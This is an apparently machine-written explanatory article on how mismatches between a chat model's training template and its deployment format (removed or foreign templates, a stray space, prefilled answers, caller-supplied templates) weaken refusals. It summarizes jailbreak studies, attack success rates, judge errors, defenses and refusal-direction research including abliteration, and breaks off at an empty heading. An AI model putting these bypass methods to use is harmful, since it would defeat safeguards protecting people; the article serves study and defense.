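# Mismatches between training and deployment formatting as a source of safety failures

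## How a conversation becomes tokens

A format mismatch is a difference between the token format in which a language model learned to behave safely and the one it receives in use. Software converts the text of a conversation into a sequence of tokens, units that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model then predicts which token comes next. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests using conversations in one layout, where fixed tokens mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. In use, a server may omit this layout, an attacker may type text that imitates its markers, or a long conversation may lose its opening instructions. A model that refuses a request in the training layout will sometimes answer the same request in another.

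### Splitting text into tokens

A tokenizer is the program that converts text into token numbers. Most tokenizers split text into subwords, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Qwen, Alibaba's series of language models, has a public tokenizer. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, it uses byte pair encoding, a method that starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring units that often occur together, so that ordinary text needs few tokens. The word "tokenization" with a space before it becomes " token" and "ization". The space is part of the token, so "are" and " are" have different numbers. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 subwords, and the tokenizer can encode any text because it can fall back on single bytes. Several sequences of subwords usually spell the same text, but the tokenizer outputs only one of them, called the canonical tokenization.

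Besides subwords, the vocabulary contains special tokens, which represent structure rather than language. In Qwen's models, token 151643 marks the end of a document, 151644 opens a turn and 151645 closes one, according to *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Programmers write these tokens as short strings of letters and punctuation, but the model receives each one as a number, which selects its own learned vector.

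The label can also appear as ordinary text. Qwen's *Tokenization*, a technical note for the earlier Qwen-7B, gives the example of a line of code that prints the label of the end-of-document token. A setting determines whether the tokenizer treats the label as plain text or recognises it as that token. In the first case, the line becomes eight tokens (1350, 9639, 91, 8691, 723, 427, 91, 82598), with the letters of the label split into "endo", "ft" and "ext". In the second, it becomes four (1350, 445, 151643, 899). The line looks the same on screen in both cases, but the two sequences share only their first token.

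Some developers first marked the structure of a conversation with plain text and later stopped. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that the company's original tokenizer encoded the markers around each user message as ordinary subwords, probably three per marker, which meant any user could type them. Later versions use token IDs that no typed string is supposed to produce.

### The chat template

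An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The usual roles are system for the operator's instructions (the system prompt), user for the user's messages, and assistant for the model's replies. Applications that call external programs often add a tool role for the results. The chat template is the rule that turns this list into one token sequence.

Many templates descend from ChatML, a format that OpenAI documented in March 2023. According to *Chat Templates*, in the newsletter asimovaddendum, OpenAI stopped documenting changes five months later, and by then ChatML had largely become the default for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Qwen, for example, uses ChatML.

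The example in the table is a message list with one entry, whose role is user and whose content is "How are you?". The last column shows this message as bare text, with no template. The numbers come from a longer test conversation that a contributor ran through the Qwen3-8B tokenizer and posted on Qwen's page for that model.

| Part of the prompt | Symbol | Characters | Tokens in the template | Tokens as bare text |
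|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn start | b | none (special token) | 151644 | |
| User role | r₁ | "user", line break | 872 198 | |
| Message | m | "How are you?" | 4340 525 498 30 | 4340 525 498 30 |
| Turn end | e | special token, line break | 151645 198 | |
| Turn start | b | none (special token) | 151644 | |
| Assistant role | r₂ | "assistant", line break | 77091 198 | |

The symbols follow Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, who write a single-turn prompt as

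x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins token sequences end to end. (The formula ignores line breaks; the table counts each one with the part it follows.) The template turns four tokens into twelve. The five tokens from the turn end onward, 151645 198 151644 77091 198, sit between the user's request and the first token of the answer. They make up the template region, and they stay the same whatever the user has asked.

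The prompt ends with the opening of the assistant's turn, which is easy to overlook. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence. Without this opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of writing a reply. A developer can also prefill the answer by putting its first words after r₂, and the model continues from there.

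Templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. Hugging Face gives the example of two models built on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a role marker before every message. Some templates also add content of their own. In Harmony, the format OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, asimovaddendum found that the rendered prompt includes the current date, a knowledge cutoff and reasoning settings, and that the developer's "system" message becomes a "developer" message. The message list is therefore a poor guide to what a model receives, and one has to look at the tokens instead.

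### Sequence boundaries, batches and length limits

Some models use a start token before the whole sequence, or an end token after it. The template in Liquid AI's *Chat Template* is close to ChatML but begins with a start token. Qwen adds neither token to its training sequences. Generation normally stops when the model produces a designated end token, which for Qwen's chat models is the end-of-turn token.

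Training programs and servers often process several sequences together in a batch. The sequences in a batch must be equally long, so shorter ones are padded with extra tokens. If the four-token bare message above shares a batch with its twelve-token version, it needs eight padding tokens. An attention mask marks which positions the model should read. The mask for the padded sequence has eight zeros and four ones, and the mask for the other has twelve ones. Qwen has no dedicated padding token, so developers commonly use the end-of-document token instead.

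The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once, including both the prompt and the answer. Qwen3's training sequences ran to 32,768 tokens, with an extension to 131,072 for some models. Truncation cuts tokens from an input that exceeds a limit. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a truncated conversation can still be well formed after losing a message that a later one depended on.

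### Where a model learns to refuse

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Models learn to answer questions, and acquire most of their refusal behavior, in later training stages. All of these stages rely on the chat template, according to the chapter.

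Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The developer shows the model complete conversations with good answers. In the Qwen3 test conversation the reply is "I'm good", and the template places an empty reasoning block (151667 271 151668 271) before the answer (40 2776 1661) and a turn end after it. Training usually adjusts the model on the assistant's tokens only, with the prompt as context. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, the quantity that training reduces is

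L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 … T.

In a refusal example the message inside x is a harmful request and y is a refusal.

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to give the chosen answer a higher score. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on post-training, derives the usual formula, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model computes its score at the end token of each answer, so the format is part of its input too. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

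In each stage, x is normally the whole rendered prompt, b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂, and training raises the probability of a refusal given that sequence. The formulas don't directly constrain what the model does when it receives m alone or inside another template. It may well refuse there too, but only because the training generalised, since no example required it. This applies to closed models as well as open ones. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt.

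### Format mismatch and training-serving skew

Jiang and colleagues use the name "format mismatch attack" for the deliberate case. The attacker sends

x′ = b′ ⊕ r₁′ ⊕ m ⊕ e′ ⊕ b′ ⊕ r₂′

where a prime marks a part that the attacker has altered or removed. The message m stays as it was. Bare text is the extreme case, in which every primed part is empty. Format mismatch in general is wider than this attack. It includes accidents, and it includes differences that the formula does not show, such as another split of m into subwords, padding that the model reads as input, or a system prompt lost to truncation.

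Engineers have long called the broader problem training-serving skew. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, defines it as a difference between performance in training and performance in serving, and lists three causes: training and serving pipelines that handle data differently, data that change between training and use, and feedback between the model and the algorithm around it. Another Google guide defines the term more narrowly, as a difference in the input data, and this definition fits chat models better. Most accidental format mismatches come from the pipelines, when training code and serving code turn the same message list into different token sequences.

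Zinkevich's check for such faults is whether a model gives exactly the same result for the same example in training and in serving. A discrepancy probably indicates an engineering error. The check works for chat models with little change, but it is simpler to compare the token lists than the answers, because answers vary from one sample to the next.

Skew can be harder to notice in a chat model than in a system that recommends apps. In the recommendation system it reduces installs, so a team that tracks installs has some chance of noticing. A chat model can keep answering sensibly in the wrong format, as Raschka observes, especially when the request is simple. If the model has stopped refusing harmful requests, that goes unnoticed until somebody sends it one.

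### Attack success rate

Researchers who do send such requests mostly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

ASR = (number of harmful answers ÷ number of requests) × 100%

The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the scoring method. Jiang and colleagues used two methods. One searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as harmful. The other uses Llama Guard 2, a model fine-tuned to classify harmful content. When they sent requests as bare text to Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, phrase matching counted 90.6% of the answers as harmful, while Llama Guard 2 counted 40.4%.

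A gap of fifty points on the same attack can arise because phrase matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even one that rambles or merely repeats the question. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a still wider gap for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. Across 50 requests and three models, phrase matching counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), while a model used to judge whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). When they read Vicuna's 50 final answers, they found that 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

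There is also no fixed correction for converting one judge's counts into another's. In the same experiments, a fine-tuned classifier counted 94 successes for the translation attack, far more than the model judge did, but none for an attack based on nested fiction, where the model judge counted 56.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels. The best of them, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one dataset (which JADES's own developers had built) and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers. On a harder dataset without any refusals, more than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge called successful were failures according to the human labels. The effect on a reported rate is simple to work out. If a share a of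 the answers is truly harmful, and the judge catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, it reports

ASR = c·a + f·(1 − a)

A model that never gives a harmful answer therefore scores f rather than zero. For JADES, f would be about 6%, though probably lower for a model that refuses outright, since plain refusals are easy to recognise. Differences of a few points between two formats may be due entirely to judge error.

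Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity validly. The number of attempts affects whether the quantities are comparable. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 39% over fifty attempts. A fair comparison of two formats keeps the requests, sampling settings, number of attempts and judge the same.

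Using the same judge throughout does not remove the problem, because its errors can depend on the format. According to Raschka, models given the wrong template tend to echo the user or write both sides of the conversation. Phrase matching counts such output as compliance. The Vicuna results fit this explanation. With the correct template, the two judges differed by less than two points (5.6% and 3.7%), and the fifty-point gap appeared only when Jiang and colleagues removed the template.

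## What a missing or altered template does to refusals

Chat models tend to answer more harmful requests when their chat template is missing. In published tests, the increase ranges from a few percentage points to more than eighty, depending on the model. Using the wrong template can have the same effect, and so can letting the caller write the first words of the model's answer.

The first broad test was ChatBug, a 2024 study that Jiang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They sent eight chat models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of short instructions that ask for things like misinformation or help with crimes. Four of the models had open weights (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and four were commercial (GPT-3.5, Gemini, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3). In some runs they removed the template or replaced it with another. In others they kept it and wrote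 the opening of the answer themselves.

### Template removed or replaced

The table gives results for the five models whose template could be changed. Each cell holds two attack success rates in percent, one measured by matching refusal phrases and one by Llama Guard 2.

| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | 52.3 / 37.9 | (own template) |
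| Mistral-7B | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 10.8 / 4.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 5.6 / 3.3 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | not tested | 86.2 / 77.7 |

Llama-3 shows the sharpest contrast. Its rate rose from 1.1% to 65.4% without a template, but was only 1.3% with ChatML, which is not its own format. Llama-3's tokenizer splits ChatML's markers into ordinary subwords instead of treating them as special tokens, so text that merely looked like a conversation was enough to keep almost all the refusals.

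Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers from one template to another. The results for both Llama models and Mistral are consistent with this, and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers in the two foreign templates than in its own. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna are exceptions. Vicuna's template was about as bad for GPT-3.5 as no template, and Vicuna answered 52.3% of the requests under ChatML. Llama-2 answered 5.6% under ChatML, although it shares Vicuna's vocabulary and so received the same tokens. The difference must come from how their developers trained them, and an operator can't infer one model's behavior in a foreign template from another's.

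Low attack success rates on bare text can also understate the risk. Because Llama-2 was the most resistant model in the table, Jiang and colleagues tested it with a combination of template removal and GPTFuzzer, a program that rewrites the user's message until the model complies. Measured by phrase matching, removal alone succeeded on 17.1% of requests, GPTFuzzer alone on 9.0%, and the combination on 99.2%. The combined rate was 83.3% as judged by Llama Guard 2.

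### Harmful answers and incoherent ones

On bare text, the judges' figures differ by 50 points for Vicuna, compared with 15 for Llama-3, about 10 for Mistral and GPT-3.5, and 4 for Llama-2. Vicuna's gap is large enough to change the ranking. Without a template, it was the worst of the four open models by phrase matching, but it did better than both Mistral and Llama-3 by Llama Guard 2. The main finding holds under both judges, since even the lower figure for Llama-3 rose from zero to 50%.

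Phrase matching counts incoherent output as a successful attack. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the ChatBug tests on newer models and counted incoherent output as a failed attack. They also measured how much each change reduced the model's accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Attack success, no template | Loss of accuracy, no template | Attack success, two other templates |
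|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.9% | 1.2% | 1.0%, 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1% | 30.2% | 5.8%, 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73.1% | 6.6% | 12.9%, 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5% | 7.0% | 19.4%, 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8% | 22.7% | 1.4%, 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 3.6% | 56.7%, 37.5% |

With the correct template, DeepSeek-7B gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the requests and the other models to fewer than 3%. The result for Llama-3 therefore still holds under a stricter count. Without the template, in contrast, Qwen2.5 lost more than a fifth of its accuracy but refused almost as often, so poor output does not reliably indicate that a model has become unsafe.

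Errors by the automatic judge could account for much of the small rates in this table. When two of the paper's authors labelled 520 answers by hand, they found that the judge caught 92.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the rest. If those error rates also hold for bare text, correcting for them with the formula from the previous section lowers Qwen3's rate from 12.5% to about 5% and makes Qwen2.5's 5.8% indistinguishable from zero. Llama-3's rate barely changes, to 70%.

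Qwen3 is also the only model here that kept most of its refusals on bare text but lost many under two other templates. One of them was ChatML, on which Qwen3's own format is based. That change must have been small, yet at least 37.5% of the attacks succeeded. The reason is hard to determine without comparing the token lists.

Very small models have had only informal testing. In January 2026, *Bypassing Gemma and Qwen safety with raw strings*, a blog post by teendifferent, described a weekend's work on four open models with one to two billion parameters. Without the template, Gemma 3 1B refused 60% of the harmful requests instead of 100%, Qwen3-1.7B refused 40% instead of 80%, and SmolLM2 refused none. All of these rates are multiples of 20%, so the test set may have had as few as five requests. The results point in the same direction as those of the larger studies, but the sizes of the drops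 are unreliable.

### Small changes to a correct template

Even a small error in the template can undo refusals. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that adding one space at the end of the prompt, after the opening of the assistant's turn, can be enough. They discovered this through an error in a different experiment, when a stray space made Vicuna answer harmful requests. For Falcon, another open model, the faulty prompt differs from the correct one by a single extra token, ID 204.

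They then tested the space on 100 AdvBench requests. Harmful answers rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM-6B, and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. The larger Vicuna-13B went from 1% to 72%, while Llama-2 stayed at 0% and Llama-3 reached only 3%. They judged answers by matching refusal phrases, and this method was right for 74 of the 80 answers they checked by hand, so the large jumps are real. For some models a punctuation mark worked as well as the space, but the output was more often gibberish. They attribute the effect to pretraining text, where a lone space usually comes before a number, which leads the model to start a list instead of refusing.

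A program that builds prompts by joining strings can easily add a stray space, and nobody will see it on screen. In 2024 it was also hard to check a prompt against the original format. Of the eight model families in the study, only Llama-3 and ChatGLM had both a description of the training template in their paper and a template file with the model, and MPT had neither.

An attacker can search for template changes that make a model answer harmful requests. TemplateFuzz does this by adapting fuzzing, a software testing method that runs a program on many altered inputs and keeps the ones that cause problems. In each round, it picks a template, has a language model rewrite one part, and tests the result on harmful requests and MMLU questions. Later rounds start from the templates that produced harmful answers without reducing accuracy on MMLU.

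After 100 rounds of searching, the best template for each of twelve open models got harmful answers to 90.5% of the requests on average. The average rose to 98.2% when a request counted if any of the best five templates worked. Accuracy fell by only 1.1%. Because the templates came from a search, these results show what a determined attacker can find, not what a typical template error does.

Shen and colleagues also let the program change only one part at a time on Llama-2-7B, which refused every request in its normal template. The best rewritten role markers reached 27.3%, and the best delimiters (the tokens and line breaks between turns) reached 55.2%. Rewriting the text of the example messages did slightly better, at 60.4%, but a message can also carry instructions, so the figures for markers and delimiters come closer to measuring the effect of format alone.

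### Prefilling the answer

A prefill leaves the template alone. Jiang and colleagues write it as

x′ = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

where s is the text that the caller puts at the start of the assistant's turn. All the special tokens are in their usual places, but the sequence is still unlike the ones in refusal training. In those examples the answer begins with a refusal, so the training loss has no term for what should follow an opening that agrees to help. This makes prefill a format mismatch in the broad sense.

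In the ChatBug tests, prefilling the reply with one short agreeable opening, the same for every request, produced harmful answers from Llama-3 84.2% of the time, according to Llama Guard 2. The rate was 83.5% for Gemini, 51.0% for GPT-3.5, 24.2% for Claude 3 and 8.5% for Claude 2.1. An opening that restated the request raised Claude 2.1's rate to 83.1% but lowered Claude 3's to 11.0%. A model's response to a single prefill is therefore little guide to how it will respond to others.

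For Gemini, phrase matching found fewer successes (70.2%) than Llama Guard 2 did. An answer can contain a refusal phrase and still give the harmful information, so phrase matching can also undercount successes.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested more recent models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models, with five versions of each kind for every request. Most of their 179 requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted only if two judge models both classified it as harmful and at least one of them rated it 4 or more out of 5 for usefulness. Neither judge saw the prefilled words. As a baseline, they sent each request the same number of times, 115, without a prefill.

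The most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74% of the requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. For nearly every model, at least one of the 23 kinds worked on close to 100% of the requests. The lowest rate was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

Two of these results are partly due to causes other than the prefill. Without any prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, which Struppek and colleagues take as a sign of weaker safety training. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more often when given the same number of tries. For GPT-OSS, the researchers left the reasoning section empty as well as prefilling the final answer, so the test changed two things at once.

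Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, reported much lower rates in April 2026. Do's *Sockpuppeting* tested 14 kinds of prefill meant to make models write malicious code or reveal their system prompt. Of 420 attempts per model, 15.7% succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 3.3% on Qwen3-32B and 1.4% on GPT-4o.

The results differ partly because Do reports success rates per attempt, while Struppek and colleagues gave the attacker several attempts per request. If attempts succeeded independently, a 15.7% success rate per attempt would mean about a 91% chance of at least one success in fourteen attempts, and 3.3% would mean about 37%. Real attempts are not independent, and the requests and models also differ, so the two studies' rates can't be compared directly. Both studies found some successes against every model that accepted a prefill.

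### What callers may change

An operator decides how much of the token sequence a caller controls. A plain chat interface accepts a list of messages and applies the template itself. Raw text completion, prefill and caller-supplied templates are common features that give the caller more control.

**Raw text completion** sends the caller's text to the tokenizer without a template. Base models need this because they have no chat format, and it suits developers who want to build the exact token sequence themselves. With a chat model, it also lets anyone send bare text, and Llama-3 answered half or more of the harmful requests when they were sent that way. *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the 2025 documentation for the widely used serving program vLLM, has one example for the chat endpoint and one for the raw endpoint, both using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model as in ChatBug.

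Commercial providers have been phasing out interfaces that let callers omit the template. In 2024, Microsoft's Azure service let callers write the entire prompt for GPT-3.5, which allowed Jiang and colleagues to remove its template. Anthropic marked its text completion interface as legacy in 2025 and announced that future models would not support it.

In 2025 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended **prefill** for skipping introductions, getting output in formats such as JSON, and keeping a character in role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature. According to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request with a prefilled answer returns an error, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. OpenAI never offered prefill. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer on the reason: "it's so effective, it gets around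 some of our policy/safety training."

The table shows how the main interfaces handled prefill when Do surveyed them in April 2026.

| Interface or serving program | Response to a prefilled answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rejects it |
| Anthropic | Rejects it for Claude 4.6; accepted it for earlier models |
| Amazon Bedrock | Rejects it |
| Google Vertex AI | Accepts it for Gemini, rejects it for Claude Opus |
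| Azure OpenAI | Accepts it |
| Ollama, vLLM, TGI (self-hosted) | Accept it unless the administrator adds a check |

Whether a model accepts prefill can depend on the provider. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's own interface blocks prefill, but Azure's did not. A team that changes providers, or starts hosting a model itself, may bring back a risk it thought it had removed.

Do recommends a simple check that rejects any request whose last message has the assistant role. No attacks succeeded against the three models behind such a check, because the requests never reached them. But callers of most chat interfaces send the conversation history themselves, so they can still invent earlier assistant replies when a user message comes last. The attacks that worked best in Do's tests combined a final assistant message with an invented earlier reply in which the assistant had agreed to follow all instructions.

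An operator who needs answers to begin in a certain way can add the opening on the server, where callers can't change it. Even an opening that looks harmless needs testing, because the beginning of a JSON object was one of the two kinds of prefill that worked best at bypassing GPT-4o's refusals.

**Caller-supplied templates** let a developer correct a faulty template, or match one used in fine-tuning, without restarting the server. They also give an attacker everything TemplateFuzz requires. According to Red Hat's documentation, vLLM ignores templates sent with requests unless the operator enables them. Operators rarely have a good reason to do so on a server that strangers can use.

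A milder option is to keep the operator's template and let callers set some of its parameters. Featherless' *Chat template kwargs*, documentation from a model-hosting company, describes this mainly as a way to turn a model's reasoning on or off or limit its length. But Sonatype's *CVE-2025-62426*, an entry on a security flaw in vLLM, describes how, before version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw, callers could use these parameters to stall a server and delay everyone else's requests. An operator can avoid most of the risk by accepting only a short list of named parameters and testing refusals under each setting.

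When callers are untrusted, the safest arrangement is for the server to accept only messages and apply a fixed template itself. A filter that checks the finished answer adds protection because it doesn't depend on the model refusing. Jiang and colleagues note that operators often avoid such filters because the filters slow responses and sometimes block harmless ones.

### Training against altered formats

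A model can also be trained to refuse harmful requests that arrive in the wrong format. Jiang and colleagues tried this adversarial training on Vicuna, fine-tuning it on harmful requests in altered formats, each paired with a refusal, and keeping 40% of the requests for testing. They also tried two defenses that don't change the model's weights. Self-Reminder adds text before and after the user's request that tells the model to be responsible. SafeDecoding uses a second, safety-tuned model to make harmful tokens less likely as the first model writes its answer. The last column gives the score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model handles conversations and instructions.

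| Defense | No template | ChatML | Same prefill for all requests | Prefill restating the request | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 52.3% | 98.5% | 90.4% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 3.8% | 78.8% | 70.4% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 75.4% | 5.0% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 epochs | 1.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 6.02 |

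(Rates are from phrase matching. An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

Twenty epochs of adversarial training almost eliminated the attacks but lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.26 points. Jiang and colleagues consider this a serious loss, comparable to going from a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 to a model weaker than the 7-billion version. Self-Reminder is easy to apply and partially defends against a missing template, but it lowered the score by almost as much and did little against prefill attacks.

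Adding harmless examples to the training data did not reliably solve the problem. In the best of these runs, MT-Bench rose to 6.36, above the original model, but a third of the attacks with ChatML and a fifth of those with the fixed prefill still worked. When Jiang and colleagues trained on the same mixture for 20 epochs instead of five, the fixed prefill succeeded 73.1% of the time and MT-Bench dropped to 5.26. Because the scores vary this much with the training settings, it is hard to attribute the 0.26-point loss to robustness itself.

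The experiment covers one early 7-billion-parameter model and a few altered formats. It does not show that the trained model would withstand formats absent from its training, such as those a program like TemplateFuzz would find. Shen and colleagues suggest varying the template throughout fine-tuning so that the model never learns to depend on one format, but they leave testing this to future work.

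### When the caller holds the weights

The interface rules don't bind someone who runs the model on their own computer. That person can write any token sequence, prefill any answer, switch off any filter, and remove the refusals altogether by editing the weights, a technique called abliteration. Struppek and colleagues used a publicly available abliterated version of Gemma 3 to write most of their prefills.

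Some readers of teendifferent's post therefore dismissed the whole subject, arguing that guardrails on open-weight models are pointless when anyone can remove them. That objection is fair for deliberate misuse of public weights. It doesn't apply to closed models or to a company's private fine-tuned model, where callers have only the access the operator gives them. It also doesn't apply to accidents that stop a model from refusing, such as the stray space in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

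## Why refusals depend on the template

When a chat model answers a harmful request that is formatted incorrectly, it has probably still detected that the request is harmful. Several experiments suggest that the model detects harm while processing the request, and that refusal depends on a later step, at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Most of these experiments kept the template intact and changed something else, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when the template is missing.

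### Abilities that safety training does not reach

One explanation is that pretraining covers far more forms of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in forms that no refusal example used. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization. Its clearest example is Base64, which writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3 refused to say which tools someone needs to cut down a stop sign, but it answered when the same question came in Base64. It had probably learned the encoding in pretraining, while its refusal examples were in more natural text.

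Bare text fits this account well, because pretraining consists largely of text without a chat template, while refusal training normally uses one. But the account doesn't predict which unfamiliar formats will weaken refusals. Llama-3, for example, kept its refusals under ChatML but not on bare text, although neither format was its own.

Wei and colleagues also described competing objectives, where training for helpfulness or for plausible text conflicts with training for safety. In one attack, the user asks the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows this harmless instruction, then helps with the request because a refusal after such a phrase would be very unusual in pretraining text. When the researchers changed the phrase to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. A prefill achieves the same thing as the enthusiastic phrase with less effort.

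### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Another explanation is that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and call it shallow safety alignment.

On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then added similar openings to the answers of base models, which had no safety training. Starting the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A base model already continues a refusal once it has started, so safety training can achieve a lot by teaching the model to start one.

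To find out whether chat models had learned much more than this, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each position k:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · log [p_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ÷ p_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chat model's and the base model's token predictions is zero when the predictions are identical. It was much higher at the first few positions than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Accordingly, prefilling more tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%.

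Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model produced itself. If the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost nothing to penalise later in the answer.

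Different training data can make the effect of safety training reach further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which often improved resistance to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested another method, Staged-Competence. Averaged over three models, it suppressed harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training.

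Shallow alignment directly explains prefill attacks, and it may also explain, less directly, why refusals depend on the template. A model computes the probabilities of its first answer token at the last token of the prompt, which in the training format is always the end of the template region. If safety training mainly adjusts the first few answer tokens, much of its effect is on the model's behavior at that position. Without the template, the prompt ends with the user's own words, so the model computes those probabilities at a position that training never adjusted for this purpose.

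### Directions for refusal and harm

Researchers can check this by looking inside the model. At every token position, a model keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which each layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these states over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

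They did this for each layer and each position in the template region, then kept the one vector that affected refusals most. To remove it from a hidden state x, they computed

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. With this component removed everywhere, 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding r instead made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

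Arditi and colleagues looked for r only in the template region, so their result cannot show that refusal depends on that region more than on the request. The "single direction" is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

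A more important distinction for format mismatch is between recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, identified a direction for harmfulness in models' hidden states, separate from the one for refusal. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether models treated the instructions as harmful. A model could therefore recognize a request as harmful and still comply if something interferes between recognition and refusal.

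### Where the decision draws its information

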